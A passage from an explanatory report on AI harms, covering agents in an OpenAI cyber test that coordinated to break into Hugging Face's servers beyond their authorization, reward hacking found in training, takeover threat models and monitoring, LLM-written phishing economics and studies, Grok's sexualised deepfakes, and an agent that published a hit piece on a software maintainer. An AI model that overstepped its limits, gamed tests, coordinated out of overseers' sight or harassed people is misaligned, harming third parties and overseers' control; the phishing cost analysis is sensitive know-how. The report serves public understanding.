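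The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the one they already had. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

A model could plausibly learn to behave like this in training. If an agent cheats and the grader does not detect it, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the phone company's complaint-closing agent is a simple example.

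OpenAI found real cases when it reviewed the research model's training. It had asked one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test to obtain the original, copied it and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time there and also received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

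Teamwork seems to have developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and it believes the models learned from this to use unofficial channels too. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level during the training run, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

This evidence does not prove that the training caused the attack. OpenAI looked for these patterns after the attack, when it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not examine the model's training. A proper test would compare the model with one trained the same way but without rewards for the cheating. Still, the explanation fits the records well, and it does not depend on the agents being hostile to Hugging Face.

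### Did the agents know they were crossing a line?

The main evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes a model generates before it acts. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking an outside company went beyond its task and then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described their actions as unintended. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, but that search covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. A chain of thought is also an imperfect guide to what produces a model's behaviour. Still, at least some agents had the relevant information, because they wrote it down before carrying on.

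Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. At least one declined to take part after describing the attack as malicious. Another kept using stolen access but avoided shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first obeyed. The second agent objected even though it had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

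No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. One wrote "We can notify? No user", and none looked for someone to tell. Several treated the message board as the authority to consult instead. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent paused because it recognized that it should not harm outside systems, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

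### What the inquiry could not establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited their inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the message boards of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, or how well the company responded. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

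OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and could remove confidential information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

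No human could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Once, it described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, Platformer reported.

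The count of messages comes from a copy of the board itself, and the dates of the break-in fit what OpenAI and Hugging Face recorded separately. The figures for motives and ethical doubts depend much more on the model's reading, so they deserve less confidence.

### A warning about takeover or a failure of security?

A few days after the report, Cotra wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in which the agents would first take over the AI company. Clark (2026) quoted her briefly in *Import AI 471* and was also worried. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

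Cotra was comparing the incident with the reward hacks known six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test to make it pass. She judged that the incident was closer to a takeover than to those cases, not that a takeover had a 50% chance of happening. The next step she feared was a group of agents that kept a hidden foothold inside an AI company and drew newer models into it. She thought agents would probably be able to establish one within six months.

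The percentage is hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale between editing a test and taking over the world. Even if the agents were past the halfway point, we would not know whether the second half was harder than the first. It is better to treat the figure as a measure of how surprised a well-informed investigator was. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and found more than a thousand working together.

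In its first statement, OpenAI gave a much narrower interpretation, saying the models had gone to extreme lengths "to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". In its technical report, it called the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in such tests when they ran with the instructions and software it gives to customers. On this view, the company made correctable mistakes by running a dangerous test in a poorly isolated environment and ignoring the alarm.

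Some outsiders were suspicious of how OpenAI presented the incident. "It was very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second," the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A company that sells powerful models may benefit from a story about how powerful they are. But the outside inquiry found more unauthorized cooperation than the first statement had described, so the incident is hard to dismiss as publicity. By 26 August, OpenAI was calling it a "warning shot".

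The security failures do not make the agents' conduct less worrying, even though better isolation might well have prevented the attack. The agents' narrow goal is what the general argument for existential risk would lead one to expect. The imaginary booking agent, for example, took over servers only to keep a website online. The real agents sought credentials, computing power and control of other systems because these might help them pass a test. Some also gathered such things because the group might find them useful, even though this did not help with their own tasks.

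However, the agents' narrow goal limited the damage. The most prolific coordinator appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face once other agents found no connection between its servers and the test. In the records up to 13 July, the investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. Agents with a longer-term aim would have had much more reason to keep and conceal what they had taken.

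Several conditions for loss of control were present. The agents acted outside their instructions, extended their own access, cooperated without permission and got past the barriers around them, while their developer failed to recognize what was happening. They were far more capable than the GPT-4 agent that ARC had tested in 2023.

The most important condition was missing, because people could still regain control. Hugging Face locked the agents out. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, and when many of their runs ended on 12 July, the attack lost its coordinators and faded. OpenAI later shut down the research model. The events of 19 July are less reassuring, because agents running on a different research model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package server.

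Agents from other companies have behaved similarly. Wijk and colleagues note that some have also improvised message boards, and they cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said that it had found nothing else in its own models' activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, although agents in other tests had entered a few outside accounts.

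### The pauses that followed

OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs when it investigated the alert of 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models, so the incident disrupted the company's main business as well as its research.

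When OpenAI published its reports on 26 August, it was deciding case by case which work could resume, with tighter limits on network access. It was also extending the automated monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in its own review, with hindsight, and the alarm of 27 June had also reached people who could have acted on it. Under the new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

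## Spam and phishing written by language models

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, but behind every fraudulent email is somebody who intends the harm.

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk. Much of it only advertises things such as dubious pills or loans. The sender of a phishing message wants money or passwords and usually poses as someone the recipient trusts. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person, and the choir fraud comes close to it. In business email compromise, the fraudster typically asks a senior employee, such as a finance director, to wire money.

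### What a model changes

Long before ChatGPT, fraudsters could either send one template to a million people or study one person and write an email that person would believe. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed the second approach on four targets in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Researching a person and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes on average, while their automated system did the same work for about four cents.

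Models also write fluently in many languages, so a fraudster's grammar no longer gives him away. Answering a victim's questions used to take up a fraudster's time, but a chatbot can do it at any hour and keep the same tone for weeks. Think Global Health's *Helping Older Adults Navigate AI Scams* describes chatbots that pose as real people on social media and dating apps while a criminal tries to get the victim's personal information. Some fraudsters add fake voices or pictures.

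Developers train their models to refuse to help with phishing, but Heiding and colleagues found these safeguards unreliable. The models never refused to research a target. Requests for phishing emails are hard to screen because an honest sender may need the same email as a scammer. For example, a real treasurer sometimes has to tell members about a change of bank.

### An invented campaign

A fraudster's profit per message is *r* × *L* − *c*, where *r* is the share of recipients who lose money, *L* is their average loss and *c* is the cost of a message. The invented figures below compare three ways of writing to 10,000 people who could each lose about $200.

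| | Same email to everyone | Tailored by hand | Tailored by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who lose money | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Victims | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Takings | $200 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost per message | $0.001 | $10 | $0.05 |
| Total cost | $10 | $100,000 | $500 |
| Profit | $190 | −$90,000 | $3,500 |
| Average loss needed to break even | $10 | $2,000 | $25 |

In this example, the hand-tailored emails deceive the most people but still lose the sender a lot of money. They would be profitable only if the average victim lost more than $2,000, so a sensible fraudster would save them for rich people and company accounts. The model's emails are less persuasive but become profitable once the average loss exceeds $25. People with little money already received bulk spam, because it costs almost nothing to send. Cheap tailoring makes it profitable to send them more convincing emails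 too.

Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation with partly real figures. They assumed that a successful phishing attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. At the click rates they measured, an expert's email and an automated one would each earn about $1.70. The expert's email took half an hour, so the fraudster would earn less than the average Russian wage. The automated email cost five cents and took about a minute of work.

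Building the system would cost roughly $16,000, which a fraudster would recover after about 10,000 targets. The number of targets is very uncertain because Heiding and colleagues had no data on how often a click leads to a payment, so they used a rate of 2.35% from legitimate online marketing. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.6%, the fraudster would need about 54,000 targets. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so they say their profit estimates are probably too high.

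### How much malicious email models write

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) studied spam and fraudulent email that the security company Barracuda collected between February 2022 and April 2025. They estimated that by the end of that period, language models were generating at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages.

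Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes detectors that researchers trained to recognize the style of machine-written text. To measure the detectors' mistakes, the researchers assumed that people had written the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so any of those emails that a detector flagged counted as a false alarm. If a detector flagged five in every thousand, for example, its false-alarm rate would be 0.5%, far too low to explain the finding that 51% of spam was machine-written.

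This check works only if people still write as they did in 2022. If fraudsters now copy the polished phrasing of machine-written emails, the detectors would wrongly flag more human-written ones. The detectors can also miss machine-written text, particularly if somebody has edited it, which is one reason to read the estimates as minimums. Because the detectors analyze only the finished email, they cannot show whether a model wrote the whole message or tidied up a fraudster's draft.

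The sample is also limited to email that Barracuda identified as unwanted or malicious. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so it can't show how models have affected fraud in languages such as Hungarian, where fluency might matter more. It doesn't cover the past eighteen months either.

According to Barracuda, machine-written spam emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but they did not put more pressure on the reader to act quickly. Some were reworded copies of the same message, which suggests that attackers were testing different versions. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reported that Asaf Cidon of Columbia University, one of the researchers, wasn't worried about machine-written spam as long as it remained plain text.

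### Tests on real recipients

Researchers test whether phishing emails written by language models persuade people by sending harmless imitations and counting the clicks. In an early test, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails people wrote using an expert method.

A year later, Heiding and colleagues found no such gap. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group sent ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by an expert, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct. The automated system gathered accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets.

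The result is only weak evidence that models had caught up with human experts, although it became well known as evidence of this. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 70%. The expert wrote one email for the whole group, offering research work, while the model wrote a separate one for each person. The participants had also signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

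Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, journalists worked with Heiding to send 108 older volunteers in the United States phishing emails written by five chatbots. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. Emails written by Meta AI, Grok and Claude drew clicks, and those by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. The test used only nine emails, which the reporters had picked from several dozen, so it can't rank the chatbots. It also can't show whether a human fraudster would have done better, because models wrote all nine.

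The best evidence so far comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's security training. For staff with information about themselves online, models looked through a few public web pages and wrote a personal email. Other staff got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by a model. One of the researchers also wrote 100 personal emails by hand from the same kind of public information, spending seven minutes on each.

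| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by a model | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the model's personal emails, but that counts some that never arrived.)

When everyone got the same email, it worked about equally well whether a person or a model had written it. Personal detail made emails more effective, and the model could add it for about three cents an email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found something similar. It compared emails that models had based on people's social media posts with real phishing emails from an industry archive, and attributed most of the model-written emails' advantage to the posts. Language models scored the emails, so the study is weaker evidence about how people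 respond.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalization nearly tripled the click rate. The gain for comparable people is probably smaller, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online. In smaller control groups of staff who did have such information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on a generic email.

More information about the recipients did not make the emails more effective. Staff whose profiles were in the longest third clicked about half as often as the others. The researchers found that the model tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the concrete details. These staff also clicked less on generic emails, so they may have been warier to begin with, though that difference could have been chance.

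The human author did more than twice as well as the model, which contradicts the 2024 finding that the two were equally effective. But this time the human wrote to each person separately, and the researchers used fairly small models that they could run on their own computers, partly because a careful criminal would do the same. A small trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles, so a criminal using the best models could probably do better than 10%. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

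None of these tests measured how many people would have lost anything. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which tested emails inside a large organization, went further than the others by counting how many recipients entered data after clicking. Of 684 people who were sent a machine-written email, 87 clicked on the link and 35 then entered data. Even a stolen password may be useless to a thief if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone.

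### What the fraud figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI reported separately on AI for the first time. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, 22,364 complaints "contained references to artificial intelligence", with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

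These shares do not measure how much fraud AI caused. Victims who don't suspect that a model wrote the emails won't mention AI, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI says the figure may be too low. But the complaints also cover faked voices, videos and profiles, and some of the victims might have lost their money to an ordinary scam anyway. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, so phishing emails are unlikely to make up most of the total.

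Complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking the sender's identity) fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). The machine-written share of malicious email was rising at the same time. The drop is evidence against the simple claim that models have caused a wave of phishing, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. Fewer people may report suspicious emails, and a fraud that starts with one may be counted in another category. Business email compromise alone cost victims $3 billion in 2025.

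Good evidence shows that criminals use language models to write email and that machine-written messages can persuade people. Nobody has shown how much of the $21 billion in losses the models caused. Bengio and colleagues found the same gap for AI-generated criminal content in general. Many cases are documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

### Filters, templates and defenders

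Language models have arguably changed spam and phishing little, because criminals already had templates that worked, email providers block most spam before anyone reads it, and defenders can use models too.

This case is fairly convincing for bulk spam. The 51% estimate describes email that a security company had already caught, and people don't lose money to messages that stay in the junk folder. In Braunschweig, the generic email written by a model did no better than the one written by a person.

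Filtering is weaker against tailored email. Czybik and colleagues had arranged for their emails to bypass the university's spam filter, but when they ran 3,949 of the emails through it, it flagged only one. Filters do better once they can recognize something a campaign reuses, such as the senders' names. Even partial success would help. If a filter stopped 90% of the model's emails in the invented campaign, the fraudster would have two victims instead of twenty and would lose $100. He would then need to take an average of $250 from each victim to break even, so people with little money would again be unprofitable targets.

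Models may be able to do some of that filtering. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails, and it identified 97% of the 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A model that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten, which would be unacceptable in any office, would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. Claude did worst on everyday phishing, where it caught 81%. Publicly available chatbots have been less dependable. Bartell (2026) gave three of them the same emails six times and found that ChatGPT's scores were highly inconsistent and that Gemini sometimes returned incomplete answers.

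Heiding and colleagues seem to have become more optimistic about defenders. In 2024, they wrote that models help attackers far more than defenders. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same experiments but suggests that defenders could keep pace.

Model developers can prevent only some of these attacks. A company that runs a chatbot can refuse requests and close accounts, but it could not have stopped Czybik and colleagues this way, because they ran open-weight models on their own machines. They put more trust in measures that limit the damage after somebody clicks, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what each account can reach. These measures protect an employer's network but would not help the choir singer, who sends the money herself. Her best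 protection is to phone the treasurer before she pays.

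## Grok's sexualised images and AI-assisted harassment

When someone posts a fake picture of a woman in a bikini under her own holiday photo, the harm happens as soon as her friends and colleagues see it. She can't make a check that would prevent it, whereas the choir singer's money can be saved with a phone call.

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording of a real person, made or altered with AI. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or intimate pictures made or shared without the consent of the person shown. It includes deepfakes of this kind as well as genuine photographs that a former partner leaks.

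### An undressing tool inside a social network

Apps and websites that "undress" people in photographs existed before Grok. Users had to find one, upload a picture and post the result somewhere themselves. Much of this material appeared on specialist forums. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

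Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X, formerly Twitter. From 29 December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. This was free at first and took no skill with images, because users could describe the change in ordinary sentences and an image generator called Aurora would make it. People who knew the woman were also likely to see the picture on X, unlike on a forum for strangers.

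Imran Ahmed, who runs the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), told the Times that earlier tools never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

### From Musk's bikini picture to the restrictions

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

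Users asked Grok to take the clothes off women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis and arrange them in sexual positions. Conger and colleagues found pictures of women drenched in fluid or holding sex toys. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. On 5 January, one of the women wrote, "Immediately delete this."

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account posts text that the model generates, so the statement is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or was doing.

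X imposed the first real restriction on 8 January (9 January in some accounts), limiting Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism pointed out that paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images, and that this was still free on Grok's website.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked these edits worldwide but blocked newly generated pictures of the same kind only where they are illegal. A week later, Grok's account did not fulfil most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

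Five months later, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

### Counting the images

Grok's account posted its output publicly, so outsiders could count both its sexualised images and its total images. Such counts are rarely possible with malicious use.

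The Times took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. It then ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which comes to at least 1.8 million when applied to the total.

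The CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from between 29 December and 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children. The CCDH scaled these counts up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,338 of children.

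The larger estimate is statistically reliable because it rests on thousands of images, but the estimate for children rests on only 101. Sampling error alone means the true figure for children could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture add further uncertainty.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women, so roughly 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. That is close to the Times's 41%, which suggests that the Times's figure is probably below the 65% estimate partly because it counted only women.

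None of these figures is a count of victims. The CCDH classed a picture as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition would include Musk's picture of himself, and it applies whether or not the person agreed or was real. Because the definition is so broad, the 23,338 images of children are not all necessarily illegal, though some commentators have treated them as if they were.

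The CCDH has also been in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January. But a newspaper using different methods also found very large numbers of sexualised images. On any of these counts, such images made up roughly half of what Grok's account produced, so it is hard to describe them as a rare abuse of the tool.

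X was also slow to remove sexualised images of children. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, 29 of the 101 such images in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

### The investigations, almost a year later

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images and took them down quickly. The investigation was still open, with no finding, when Ofcom updated its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. By then Ofcom had set aside the part of the case about children's access to pornography, after X corrected a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue,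 whichever is greater. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own case into X and xAI in February.

The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before for unrelated breaches such as deceptive design. The Grok case was still undecided early in December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that it should be an easy one. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have included Grok in its reports, though X might reply that Grok is a separate service from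 another company.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same month and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. France, India, Australia and Brazil also began inquiries. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

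### Whom the laws bind

Several laws bear on such images, and each places its duties on different people.

| Law | Person who requests or shares the image | Platform that carries it | Maker of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK criminal law | May not share, create or request it without consent | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| UK Online Safety Act | No duty | Must assess and limit the risk, and remove illegal images quickly | Bound only in some cases, for example if the tool makes pornography |
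| US Take It Down Act | May not publish it without consent | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty as a maker |
| EU Digital Services Act | No duty | Must assess and reduce the risk, if very large | Bound only through the platform |
| EU ban of December 2026 | Bound only when acting professionally | No duty as a platform | May not market the tool without adequate safeguards |

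The Take It Down Act, which the US passed in 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and it treats deepfakes like real photographs. It does not ban making such images. Its rule that platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request took effect only in May 2026, after Grok's sexualised images had spread in January. Most people who see a social media post see it on the first day, so an image can reach most of its audience before the deadline.

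Ofcom (2026) explained that under British law it has been an offence since 6 February to create such an image or ask for one, as well as to share it or threaten to. However, the Online Safety Act covers only services where users share things with one another, search engines, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that generates images for a single user without searching the web mostly falls outside the Act. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, though it could investigate X for carrying them.

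The EU ban, an amendment to its AI Act, fills that gap by targeting the tool. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the ban covers not only apps built to undress people but also a general tool if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate safety measures. Grok in early January fits that description fairly well. Breaches can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

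The EU ban's wording may still leave out much of what happened on X. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the images that caused public anger included fakes of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. A bikini covers the intimate parts, so a ban on showing them might not apply. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban also does little about individuals who make fake nudes of a classmate for fun, because the AI Act does not apply to people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes, which leaves those cases to national criminal law.

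On the first day of enforcement, a German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the AI Act. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Pressure on app stores and search engines may achieve more than pursuing small websites one by one.

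### The user's fault or the product's?

X says the person who typed the request is responsible. Anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, a spokesperson said, according to TechSpot. The company says it removes such content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. This was its first lawsuit against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

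This defence has considerable merit. Users chose the victims and wrote the requests, and many must have known that the women had not agreed. Ordinary photo-editing software can produce the same pictures, and few people would blame its maker. Grok typically refused to generate full nudity even in early January, and X imposed a broad restriction within two weeks of Musk's post. A filter can also block legitimate requests, such as a swimwear shop asking for a picture of its model in a bikini, because an image tool cannot determine whether she has signed a contract. Musk opposed restrictions on free speech grounds, according to Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*.

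Grok differs from photo-editing software in who publishes the picture. Someone who fakes a picture with an editing program must post it themselves. With Grok, the company's software made the picture and the company's account posted it, so X was hardly just hosting a user's upload.

xAI was also much better placed than anyone else to prevent the harm. Its crude restriction of 8 January immediately cut the number of images, which suing users one at a time could never do when there are more than a million images. xAI had reason to expect the problem, since it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August. For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly consisted of two or three people.

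Several lawsuits therefore blame the product. Vergnolle cites one complaint alleging that xAI failed to build in "industry-standard guardrails" and another alleging that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle goes further and attributes motives to the company, concluding that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence for these motives is much weaker than the evidence that safeguards were missing.

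Users are still responsible for what they request, even if the product is also at fault. A court could convict a man for requesting a sexualised image of his colleague and also find that xAI should have blocked the request. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, evidently takes the second possibility seriously. It owned xAI by the time it filed for its stock market launch, and Clubic reported that the filing put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

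### Harassment in words

Harassment can also consist only of text, and language models can write threats and lies about a person as easily as they write phishing emails. A man with a grudge against a neighbour could have a model write complaints to her employer from fifty invented customers, each in a different style.

Stalkers have also used chatbots. In a Massachusetts case, a man pleaded guilty in 2025 to cyberstalking a university professor. His harassment included setting up sexual chatbots that posed as her and gave strangers her home address. Stalkers were already doing something similar with fake dating profiles, but they had to answer the messages themselves, whereas the chatbots could talk to any number of strangers without his involvement. Prosecutions like this one don't show how common such abuse is.

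In all these examples a person chose the target. It is less clear who chose Scott Shambaugh.

### The agent that attacked a software volunteer

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small change to make the program faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

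The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for setting up agents that act largely on their own. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post's web address included the phrase "gatekeeping in open source".

In its coverage of the incident, Ars Technica then published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written or said. In a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to fetch quotes from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that it had invented some instead. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Presumably nobody there meant him any harm, so this was a harmful error in honest use of AI, although it arose from a case of harassment.

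The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's summary of the operator's account, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

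If the operator told the agent to go after Shambaugh, this was malicious use, and the agent was only a new means of publishing abuse. If the agent treated his refusal as an obstacle and chose to attack him, it was a small case of a system's own misconduct, closer to the break-in at Hugging Face than to the choir fraud. It is also possible that the operator told the agent to be combative and never back down, in which case the operator did not order a particular attack but should have expected one.

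The operator said the agent's purpose was to contribute code, which suggests that the operator did not directly order the angry post. But the operator is anonymous and has an obvious interest in saying so. The agent's output alone cannot settle the matter, because the same post could have come from any of the three.

The operator's conduct during the six days is easier to judge. Whoever chose the target, the operator could have switched the agent off and taken the post down once it was public. If the operator knew about the post, leaving it up allowed the harm to continue, even if the agent had started it. If the operator didn't know, they were running an agent that could publish accusations against real people without anyone checking. The companies behind the models would have struggled to step in, because each saw only part of the agent's work.

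A rule that a person must approve anything an agent publishes about someone would have dealt with either case, because the operator would have either stopped the post or been responsible for publishing it.

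## Political persuasion and covert influence campaigns

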